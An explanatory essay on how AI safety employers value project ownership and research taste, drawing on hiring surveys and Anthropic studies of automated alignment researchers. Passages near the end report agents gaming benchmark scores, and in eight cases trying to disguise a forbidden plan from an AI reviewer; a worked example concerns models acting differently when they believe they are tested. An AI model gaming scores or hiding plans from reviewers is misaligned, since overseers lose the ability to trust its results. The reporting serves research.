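# Project ownership and research taste in AI safety hiring

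## What project ownership and research taste mean

Project ownership means taking responsibility for a project from scoping to finished result, including the problems nobody assigned. Research taste is judgement about open-ended research decisions, such as which question to pursue, which experiment to run and when to stop. People who hire for AI safety often say that plenty of junior candidates can do an assigned task, but few can pick a good question, cut it to a manageable size and finish the work without close supervision. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, a summary of interviews by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, reports that the main difficulty is finding people who can "own and lead work independently" and who care deeply about AI risk.

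Several kinds of organisation hire for AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Most of the nonprofits are small. FAR.AI, which describes itself as one of the largest independent institutes, has a little over thirty staff. University groups do related research, and policy organisations turn technical findings into proposals that governments can use.

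Fellowships lead into all of these. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, many of them from the organisations that later hire fellows. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some employers leave this stage entirely to the fellowships. Redwood Research's *Careers* page, for instance, directs prospective fellows to MATS or to Astra, a similar programme.

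### Execution, scoping and ownership

Execution is carrying out research tasks that someone else has already defined, such as writing the code for an agreed experiment, running it and plotting the results. It can take a lot of skill. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS's 2024 report on 31 interviews with senior people in the field, warns that many software developers would risk being overwhelmed by the codebase of a large AI company. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied in the comments that one of the team's major papers would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard engineering problems.

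Scoping means narrowing a broad question to one that a team can answer with its available time, people and computing power. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, describes the related task of turning vague worries about AI into precise questions that someone can work on. Africa treats this task and the choice of direction as a different, scarcer kind of work than technical execution.

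Ownership is harder to define because it shows mostly in what people do when their instructions don't cover a situation. *Operating Values*, the staff principles of Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the field, contrasts ownership with carrying out instructions exactly as written. An employee with ownership finds out why a project exists, looks for a better way to do it, and may conclude that nobody should do it.

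Ben Kuhn, who works at Anthropic, uses the word "agency" for much the same trait in *Impact, agency, and taste* (2025). People who have it hold themselves accountable for reaching a goal, while others feel accountable only for doing some work. *The Agency Gap* (Congdon, 2025) highlights Kuhn's comparison of two ways to meet a deadline at the end of the month. The first is to get people started as soon as possible. The second is to list everything that has to happen, schedule it backwards from the deadline, and check that the longest chain of dependent tasks fits and that there are enough staff. The first approach requires someone else to keep watching the project and clearing its obstacles. Kuhn's standard for the second is that colleagues can stop worrying about the project.

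In Kuhn's own example of agency, Kuhn argued against doing an assigned task. During a work trial at Anthropic in late 2022, Kuhn was assigned to build a custom scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run when on a shared computing cluster. After watching the team for a week, Kuhn began to worry that the scheduler would create more maintenance work for the people who looked after the cluster, who were already overworked. Kuhn suggested postponing the project, and later judged that it would, on balance, have hurt its goal of making the cluster work well.

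### Three definitions of taste

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) defines research taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Most people seem to mean this when they use the term casually. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to measure something close to this in *TASTE*, by testing whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals.

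Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, uses a broader definition. In his 2025 call for fellows, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he describes good taste as "choosing interesting problems and making good decisions". The second part covers judgments made throughout a project, including whether an odd result deserves a closer look, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and how much the write-up can honestly claim.

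The third definition comes from John Teichman's report for MATS on 23 interviews in late 2025. It covers spotting promising directions, scoping projects and setting priorities, all "without constant guidance". That last phrase adds a condition about how much supervision someone's judgement needs, while Olah and Nanda describe only how good the judgement is.

A researcher might design excellent experiments but always take the topic from a mentor and check each decision before acting. This person has shown little taste by Olah's definition, a good deal by Nanda's, and not enough by MATS's. Nanda's definition is probably the most useful for hiring, since most of the decisions in a research job come after someone has chosen the problem. Independence fits better under ownership. If taste included it, a manager who says "our candidates lack taste" might mean that they make bad choices, or only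 that they check too often before acting.

### A worked example

The project below is invented, but its subject is a current research topic. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, which describes the research he supervises, mentions work to stop models realising that they are in a test. A fellow has three months, an hour a week with a mentor and a modest computing budget. The mentor suggests the broad question of whether a language model answers differently when it believes someone is testing it. If it does, safety tests may make the model look safer than it is, because the good behaviour could disappear in ordinary use.

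| Week | What the fellow does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks one version of the question: does the model refuse harmful requests more often when it believes it is in a test? | Taste |
| 1 | Cuts the project to two freely downloadable models and 200 requests | Scoping (taste and ownership) |
| 2 | Plans backwards: a draft in week 10, so the main runs must end by week 7 | Ownership |
| 2 | Decides how to change the model's belief while changing nothing else | Taste |
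| 3–4 | Writes the prompts and the code to that design, runs both models, scores the answers with an automatic grader | Execution |
| 5 | Reads a hundred answers by hand, unasked, finds that the grader counts hedged but harmful answers as refusals, and repairs it | Ownership |
| 6 | Finds a gap in one model and none in the other, and chooses to pursue the gap | Taste |
| 7 | Loses the computing cluster for four days, borrows time elsewhere and drops the least useful run | Ownership |
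| 8 | Runs the follow-up experiment | Execution |
| 9 | Stops, although a third model would be interesting | Taste |
| 10 | Makes the plots and drafts the methods section | Execution |
| 11 | Trims the main claim to what the evidence supports | Taste |
| 12 | Chases comments, answers them and publishes | Ownership |

The design decision in week 2 matters most. The better design keeps the request identical, word for word, and varies one sentence before it, which tells the model either that the conversation is part of an evaluation or that it comes from a live customer. Even then, mentioning an evaluation may simply work as a hint to be careful, so the fellow also asks the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, to estimate how likely it is that the conversation is a test. The more obvious design compares prompts that look like exam questions with prompts from real users. Those also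 differ in tone, length and subject, any of which could explain a gap in refusals, so the result would mean very little even if all the code ran perfectly.

Those ratings make the follow-up possible. In week 6 the fellow could try to explain why the second model shows no gap, but there are dozens of possible reasons, and a month might not be enough to identify the right one. The fellow can make a sharper prediction about the first model. If belief drives the refusals, the gap should be widest where that model rates a test as most likely. Checking this takes a few days, and either result would be evidence about whether belief drives the refusals.

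Some of these labels are debatable. Reading the hundred answers in week 5 takes taste, to suspect that the grader might be wrong, and ownership, to spend two dull days on a task nobody assigned. Scoping is labelled as both because knowing what to cut takes judgement, and making sure the rest fits into twelve weeks is part of being responsible for the result.

The labels also depend on who made the decisions. If the mentor had supplied the question, the design and the follow-up in their weekly meetings, the fellow would have carried out the project and owned part of it, but the published paper could have looked the same.

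### How the traits come apart

Two other fellows could fail at the same project in different ways. The first keeps to the schedule, repairs the grader, recovers from the cluster failure and publishes in week 12, but uses the obvious design, so nobody can tell whether the model reacted to being in a test or to the style of an exam question. The second sees the flaw in that design on the second day and explains the right comparison well, but waits after the cluster failure for someone to mention that it is working again, and still has half the runs missing in week 12. Kuhn writes in *Impact, agency, and taste* that people without taste are likely to work towards the wrong thing, while people without agency are likely to get nowhere even when they aim at the right one. Someone else needs to choose the first fellow's questions and keep the second fellow's work moving.

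Kuhn thinks most people's taste is specific to small areas, as small as the design of a language model's personality. Kuhn first developed taste in software design, but still misjudged a proposal by colleagues at Anthropic to rewrite the code that serves the company's models. Kuhn had little context on that codebase and doubted the rewrite would be worthwhile. The colleagues went ahead anyway, and in about a week they made the system several times more efficient. Employers probably shouldn't assume that an accomplished researcher's taste will carry over from another field.

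### Researcher types and levels of taste

Much of the discussion of AI safety hiring uses three types of contributor that yams and colleagues drew from their interviews. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new research agendas, which are sets of connected questions that a team works on for months or years. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are among the examples they give. Iterators advance an existing agenda through fast, well-chosen experiments, and the model example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do their best work managing people, coordinating projects or communicating results.

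All three types need project ownership, but they differ more in research taste. An experienced Iterator makes strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run as soon as computing power is available. A Connector chooses between whole research agendas, using theoretical models of what could go wrong with AI. An Amplifier can get by with less of either kind of taste, often as deputy to someone whose taste is stronger.

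The types aren't sharply separated, and yams and colleagues say that experienced researchers are often hard to classify. They list both Olah and Nanda as Iterators. But when Ryan Kidd of MATS explained the types in the January 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the host credited Olah and Nanda with partly defining their field.

These types reflect two levels of taste. Researchers use project-level taste to choose the next experiment, as in weeks 2 and 6 of the example, and agenda-level taste to choose a new research direction, such as deciding that models' awareness of tests deserves a team for two years. FAR.AI's advertisement for a *Research Scientist* lists taking ownership of existing agendas separately from exploring new directions where the signs of progress may be unclear. The taste test that MATS gives applicants seems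 to measure project-level taste. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), one successful applicant describes a fictional AI scenario that called for hypotheses and a ranking of possible follow-ups.

Employers' demand for the two levels has differed greatly. In the 2024 interviews, company safety teams wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments, while small nonprofits had little use for another Connector because most had formed around one founder's ideas. Kidd said in 2026 that almost nobody hires Connectors, since the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations. Weak hiring demand doesn't make Connectors' work unimportant, though. One reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

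The gap may be narrowing. In a comment on the late-2025 report for MATS, its author wrote that the large companies still want Iterators but expect AI to take over much of what Iterators do within a few years. They have started to look for a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

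## What employers have reported since 2023

Research taste hardly came up in the earliest of these interviews, whose results a contractor for MATS published in February 2023. Seven current and former mentors described which fellows had impressed them and what the others lacked. They put perseverance first, saying that many fellows lost heart when they couldn't quickly find a promising research direction or when their first one or two ideas failed, while the best stayed curious even without a clear direction. The mentors also valued resourcefulness (such as finding the right person to ask when stuck), a concrete understanding of the AI safety problem, experience with language models, and concise communication.

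A reader suggested that mentors might be uncomfortable saying their best fellows were simply cleverer. The interviewer replied that there are acceptable ways to say this, such as praising someone's judgement or research taste. The interviewer had listened for such praise and rarely heard it.

Most of what the mentors described is closer to ownership than to taste. They complained that fellows gave up looking for a research direction, and seldom that fellows chose a bad one. But they were judging newcomers from two cohorts in 2022, not necessarily people they were about to hire. Poor taste may also be hard to notice when a mentor corrects the worst choices.

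### The MATS studies of 2024 and 2025

A year later, yams and colleagues tested a common claim that research leadership was AI safety's main bottleneck. They conducted 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, and combined the answers into an anonymous consensus view. They found the claim somewhat accurate, mostly for mid-sized organisations that needed more leadership capacity. Even there, people skills often mattered more than original insight.

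Their ranking of needs varied by type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

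The last row is partly an inference. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established research directions, which yams and colleagues took as a preference for Iterators.

Connectors appear only once, in second place. Academics rated them more highly than companies or small nonprofits did, and most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. When asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have good ones. In the comments, a co-author recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

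For the follow-up, Teichman conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them involved in technical work. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate" for technical roles. The report also lists gaps in more ordinary skills, such as navigating a large codebase and coordinating with other teams. For governance roles, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience.

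Teichman also found that employers still strongly preferred Iterators. The two findings are compatible because Iterators need plenty of project-level taste. In 2024, the company teams particularly wanted Iterators who could design and run a series of experiments without stopping to write up each intermediate result. The author who recalled the request for 50 Iterators added that Iterators would be even more useful if they had enough taste to design their own follow-ups. Ryan Kidd, who edited the 2024 report and helped edit the later one, said on Cognitive Revolution that Iterators are active researchers with strong taste.

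The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both found strong demand for people with good project-level taste, and neither found much immediate demand for people to set new agendas.

The later report gives taste more prominence, but this is weak evidence that employers' needs changed. The 2024 team ranked types of people, while Teichman listed missing skills, and an employer could easily want more Iterators while complaining that the ones who apply have poor taste. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. Teichman's claim is also about how hard taste is to cultivate, and a skill that is very hard to teach isn't necessarily the hardest to hire for.

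### Ownership in interviews and job advertisements

BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers from organisations doing technical research, policy work and communications. It gives no date for the interviews, but people were citing them by April 2026. BlueDot combined the managers' answers into example profiles to illustrate what "own and lead" means. In these profiles, a research lead can take a study from scoping the question through to explaining the findings to different audiences. An engineer who manages nobody can turn vague requirements into a working system, even in an unfamiliar setting. A communications lead has run projects with large budgets.

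Three of the four profiles describe only leads, so the finding may partly mean that small organisations want experienced staff. Few people have five years of direct AI safety experience, and BlueDot reports that employers will accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. Even so, its interviews suggest that ownership is in demand in more kinds of jobs than research taste is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguished ownership from research taste when it recruited for a team that studies whether safety tests of AI models can be trusted. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, covers two jobs, both of which require someone who takes ownership and is happy to define their own agenda as well as contribute to shared goals. Only the scientists need "good research taste", which UK AISI defines as identifying what is important,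 choosing productive directions and avoiding dead ends. The scientists also own the evidence from experiment to written report, while the engineers build the systems that make the experiments possible.

Other employers describe much the same job without using the word "taste". FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* scopes research directions, runs the experiments, analyses the results and writes them up. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers, advertised for researchers in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025). Its chief executive manages the team, but team members lead individual projects. Applicants didn't need a degree or industry experience, but they had to have designed and run experiments and be able to test other explanations for their results. The fellow in the worked example used this kind of taste in week 2.

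Not every employer asks for project ownership or research taste. Redwood Research lists a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and collaboration and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. It probably cares about taste anyway, given that its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is a standard example of a Connector. One can therefore infer little from a job advertisement. Employers can list as many good qualities as they like, and the list doesn't show which ones applicants turned out to lack.

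Job advertisements are better evidence about seniority. The anonymous *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026, leaving out the large AI companies. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, but the result fits BlueDot's finding that employers want people who can start work without much help.

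### The case for managers and generalists

In 2024, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed that large companies mainly needed Iterators. The team considered manager its most important open role, because a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. It had struggled to find someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's research agenda.

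One of the report's authors replied with a rough estimate that each manager makes it possible to hire five to ten more Iterators. If the manager deserves credit for half of that team's output, and the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired the team, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees. But the author also estimated that five new safety teams would need only five to ten managers, compared with 25 to 50 Iterators. A manager can therefore be the most valuable next hire even when most vacancies are for researchers.

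The shortage also depends on how organisations define the job. Kidd compared hiring a research manager to hitting two bullseyes, because the person needs both research experience and skill with people. Kidd expected Anthropic to relax its requirements if the shortage became severe enough, and gave the example of Google DeepMind, which has separate people managers and research leads.

Some growing organisations in the 2024 study wanted an Amplifier with strong vision and taste, but had noticed that people with those qualities tended to be worse at compromise. Their existing leaders could supply the taste, so they looked mainly for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety. They considered taste a bonus, but too much of it could be a drawback if it came with strong opinions about strategy.

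Later reports also describe shortages of people other than researchers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a large job board, surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that these leaders had the most trouble finding excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Research taste isn't on the list, but the survey covered more than technical research and its answers describe types of people, so the list could easily have omitted taste even if research teams were short of it.

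In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a substantial bottleneck. It said that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves, and that project managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers without being great researchers. It also reported shortages of founders, communicators, and executives who had managed teams of thirty or more.

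The organisers of a new residency for generalists made the broadest version of this argument in April 2026. They used "generalists" to mean people who run projects and organisations, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff, recruiters and founders. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and roughly seven other programmes with around 300 places. They reported, from their own experience and conversations with employers, that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer people who meet the core requirements.

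This measures scarcity more directly than a list of desirable traits does, but it comes from hiring rounds that the organisers didn't identify. It also depends heavily on what counts as qualified. If dozens of applicants could run an assigned experiment well but only two or three of them could have chosen it, an employer who wanted researchers able to choose experiments could still have a serious shortage.

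Several people who replied thought that employers were creating part of the generalist shortage themselves. One, who worked in operations at a think tank, argued that a good programme manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, so employers may overvalue AI safety knowledge. Another had spent more than twelve years building organisations, but employers kept rejecting their CV because it showed no work in AI safety. There was plenty of interest, with about 1,500 people applying for the residency's 15 to 30 places.

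One of the organisers answered that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that people who don't understand the field tend to get them wrong. The organiser said the key consideration was how much ownership the role required. Employers want ownership in both generalists and researchers, so neither group is really an alternative to people with ownership. The rival rankings are mainly evidence against the claim that research taste is scarcer than other skills, such as managing people.

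*AI safety is maturing* (2026), a smaller study, also complicates the claim about generalists. It draws on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people in governance and in organisations that train and support others in the field. One leader of a small research organisation no longer had trouble hiring, having filled its latest operations job through a referral. Several others said junior candidates were plentiful, but people with years of experience in management, operations or policy were hard to find. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, though a commenter doubted this would work without a lot of individual mentoring.

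*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board's staff had labelled 43% of the jobs as needing research skills and 14% as needing management skills. Among the 349 leadership jobs, the figures were 8.6% for research and 52.4% for management. Research jobs were more common overall, but they may also have been easier to fill. Zurek warns that the board probably misses many senior jobs and that the labels cover only the most important skills. There is no label for ownership or taste, so the data can't show how scarce they are.

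### Limits of employer surveys

None of the interview studies reports how many people named research taste or ownership as the main problem. Teichman's report would be compatible with 15 of the 23 interviewees mentioning taste unprompted or with only four agreeing when asked about it, and the first would be much stronger evidence. Most interviewees are also anonymous, so if the same person spoke to MATS twice and then to BlueDot, a reader would count three employers agreeing.

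The studies are less independent than their number suggests. MATS commissioned the 2023 interviews and ran the two larger studies. 80,000 Hours based its January 2026 article largely on a conversation with Kidd, although it said other leaders had told it similar things. MATS is well placed to do this work because its mentors and alumni are spread across the field, but any blind spot it has probably affects most of the published evidence.

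Many of these organisations also run training programmes. BlueDot ends its summary by recommending its own free course, and the residency's organisers announced it in the same post that described the shortage it was meant to address. They may have started these programmes because they saw a real need, so this isn't a reason to dismiss their findings. MATS has also published conclusions its own applicants might not welcome. In 2024 it reported that many aspiring Connectors were applying but few employers wanted to hire them.

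The hardest problem, which also underlies the comparison between Connectors and chief executives, is that hiring surveys cover only existing organisations, most of which already have someone to set their direction. A person with excellent agenda-level taste might be most useful founding an organisation nobody has thought of yet, a role no current employer would advertise. When a reader raised this in 2024, the MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found new organisations. Teichman's report goes a bit further and suggests that training people to set research agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones, even though employers mostly ask for the latter.

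## Why employers want people who need little supervision

AI safety now has far more trained juniors than senior researchers have time to supervise. The generalist residency's organisers forecast 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. In late April 2026, a review drawing on about three years of published hiring evidence gave the same forecast, probably repeating theirs. It also reported that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on the reviewer's own, then unpublished, research. Neither figure comes with a calculation.

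In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a MATS staff member reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when about 7% of those who completed every stage were accepted. Fellows' technical ability rose over the same period. MATS also became choosier about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. So plenty of people are willing to mentor, at least part-time for a few months, but MATS would choose only some of them.

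The harder step is getting hired after the fellowship. Teichman's interviewees told MATS that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Employers who don't have time to train people therefore look for those who can contribute from the start with little help.

Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision. That is enough for two juniors who need five hours each, or for ten who need one. If they all do equally good work with the help they need, the ten produce five times as much as the two. A junior who needs five hours would have to be five times as productive as one who needs one hour to be an equally good use of the senior researcher's time. An employer with little time for supervision can therefore sensibly choose a good candidate who needs little help over a brilliant one who needs a lot.

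Needing little supervision matters less when money is the constraint rather than supervisors' time. An employer with ten hours of supervision to spare but money for only two salaries should hire the two best researchers and give them all the help they need.

Many employers seem to be in the first situation. Ryan Kidd said on the Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers say they have the money and a clear need to hire, but too few candidates who meet their bar. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling. In teams growing this fast, Kidd said, the main question is whether someone is good enough to justify "the extra management overhead" and could soon manage others. Kidd believed that one manager on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports. If that manager spent ten hours a week on supervision, each person would get about 33 minutes.

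Fear of hiring the wrong person makes employers even more selective. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation had 670 applications for one job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet some jobs stayed open for months, and interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. That caution makes more sense if a weak hire would need more supervision than the team can give. But the applicants interviewed came from fields such as policy, law and operations, so this is only indirect evidence about junior researchers.

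### Could research managers relieve the shortage?

If supervision is scarce, whether a candidate is independent enough depends partly on the employer. Someone who needs two hours of help a week is independent enough for a manager with five reports, but not for one with 18. With more managers, employers could hire some of the candidates they now reject.

The co-author who estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators also thought that each research agenda in the 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues could probably absorb more than 100. The main obstacle was a lack of managers, and money mattered less. These rough figures come from a comment thread, but they suggest that adding managers, as well as finding better candidates, could help fill the gap.

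MATS already employs research managers to support fellows alongside their mentors. They help with planning, break large tasks into smaller ones, and look for problems that fellows haven't mentioned. In a recruitment post, MATS reports that fellows think this support helps them get 18% more done on average. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, points out that with about six fellows per manager, the gains add up to roughly one extra fellow's work. Filan calls the figures plausible but not obviously right. The figures are much lower than the co-author's estimate, partly because they measure help to existing fellows, not the extra hires that a manager makes possible.

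The main objection is that a manager can't supply scientific judgement. MATS wants research managers to have a technical background so that they can give useful feedback, but they aren't the main people moving the research forward. How much they could help therefore depends on what juniors use supervision for. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours for supervision and each junior needs five, with three spent on planning and clearing obstacles and two on scientific decisions. If a research manager takes over the first three, the senior researcher can support five juniors instead of two. But if four of the five hours are scientific, the manager can take over only one, and the senior researcher can still support only two juniors, with two hours left over.

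In the invented project, a research manager would probably discover within a week that the second fellow was still waiting for the computing cluster, but could easily miss the flaw in the first fellow's experiment. More research managers would therefore probably ease the shortage of ownership much more than the shortage of taste.

More managers wouldn't help every employer. Teichman found that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them. Small employers also have a reason to underinvest in training. A junior who needs five hours of supervision a week now might need only one hour a week two years from now, and later supervise others, but by then may be working for somebody else.

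### AI and the demand for execution

The second cause is that AI does more of the execution. In late 2025, some teams at large AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. They noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. These are impressions from a year ago, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

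The interviewees expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, and research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, though Kidd predicted from the same trend that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Employers' forecasts deserve some caution, because predictions about future needs in the 2024 interviews were not consistent.

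There is less evidence about whether junior hiring has already fallen. Only 6% of vacancies in the June 2026 snapshot were open to people early in their careers, but the snapshot covers a single day, so it can't show a trend. Kidd thought young people still had a strong chance because many of them use the newest tools constantly.

A senior researcher with ten spare hours can now spend them directing AI agents instead of people. A junior researcher who needs five of those hours has to be worth more than what the agents could produce with the same supervision. The better the agents are at research, the harder that is.

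### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested this directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem resembles the one people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

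A method's score was the proportion of a performance gap that it recovered. If the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% after training on the correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

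The agents' success didn't fully carry over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another leading method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected their own implementation was partly to blame. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as submitting both possible answers to a test question to see which raised the score.

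Wen and colleagues conclude that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can raise their scores without exploiting flaws. They also question how much taste matters, suggesting that if only results count, trying a wide variety of ideas might work as well as being good at picking them. In their experiment, though, people supplied some of the variety. Agents given different, loosely worded starting directions improved faster and reached higher final scores than agents that chose for themselves, most of which drifted towards the same few approaches.

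The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared agents with experienced researchers. It covered ten known problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than being truthful). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on a small model. Separately, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

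Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. The result may mostly show how much it helps to test an idea and try again, which the researchers would normally have done too.

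Another part of the study is more informative about taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Starting directions did help in the first study, so the results seem to conflict. But the second study used a newer model, its agents began with a survey of earlier research, and its human ideas were much more specific than the first study's loose directions.

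The web version by Chen and colleagues shows that all ten winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguard against lost abilities reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Still, the approach came closer to working on a production model than it had in the first study. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

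### Which parts of taste AI makes less scarce

In both studies, the agents were trying to raise a measurable score. Another version of the second paper has a narrower title that reflects this, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). When there is a trustworthy score, AI makes one part of project-level taste, choosing which method to try next, much less scarce. A team that can test 150 methods in two days has less need for someone who can guess the best one in advance. Wen and colleagues also found that agents without a fixed workflow ran quick, small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment, a habit employers value in Iterators.

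People still made the decisions that made the scores meaningful. In the second study, they chose the ten problems and read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They also hid one benchmark per problem from the agents to check that any improvement was real. This check was important because training against only one benchmark didn't produce improvements that carried over to others. The fellow in the invented project used the same kind of judgement to design a fair comparison in week 2 and to notice in week 5 that the grader was wrong.

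Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in late October, studied people and AI agents creating benchmarks together and found that people still played a "pivotal role", particularly in coming up with ideas. Agents also struggled on a new test of their ability to pinpoint cheating. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and concluded that they behaved more like engineers optimising a system than fully autonomous researchers. They could find practical directions and make them work, but only within a bounded problem.

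In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, groups it with conceptual work, and thinks AI could take over the rest of experimental research without taking over benchmark design. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) hopes that automating the measurable tasks will free researchers to work out how AI could cause harm, design new metrics and interpret surprising results. This would make agenda-level taste more valuable, along with the part of project-level taste used to decide what to measure and whether to believe the results.

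That advantage may not last. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered problem into a realistic test, which would automate some of the work people did in their study.

The effect on ownership is harder to judge. Agents can already work for two days unprompted, so persistence alone may become less valuable. But Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran the same method in the hope of scoring better by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed it. Whoever is responsible for such a project has to make sure that a person or another system catches the cheating before the results go out.

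## How the two traits are recognised and learned

A finished paper rarely shows who chose the question or whether the candidate checked the data without prompting, but someone who worked alongside the candidate usually knows. That is probably why employers told MATS that they trust direct collaboration, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They have so little time for supervision that they can't risk many hiring mistakes.

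Who gives the endorsement also matters. Employers gave academic references little weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They would learn more from a safety researcher who has mentored thirty fellows and recommends only three, especially if the employer had already hired one of them.

Fellowships give mentors this closer view, but employers said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. In the invented project, the fellow chose one question, one design and one follow-up in twelve weeks, and met the mentor every week. The mentor has only these few decisions to judge, and some of them may reflect luck or a hint in a meeting.

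Employers therefore wanted to evaluate people for longer, in realistic conditions. Some also suggested a four-week work trial purely for hiring, which would produce little research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Such a trial should reveal more about ownership than about taste, because four weeks is probably long enough to see whether someone follows up on a broken computing cluster but too short to find out whether they chose a good question.

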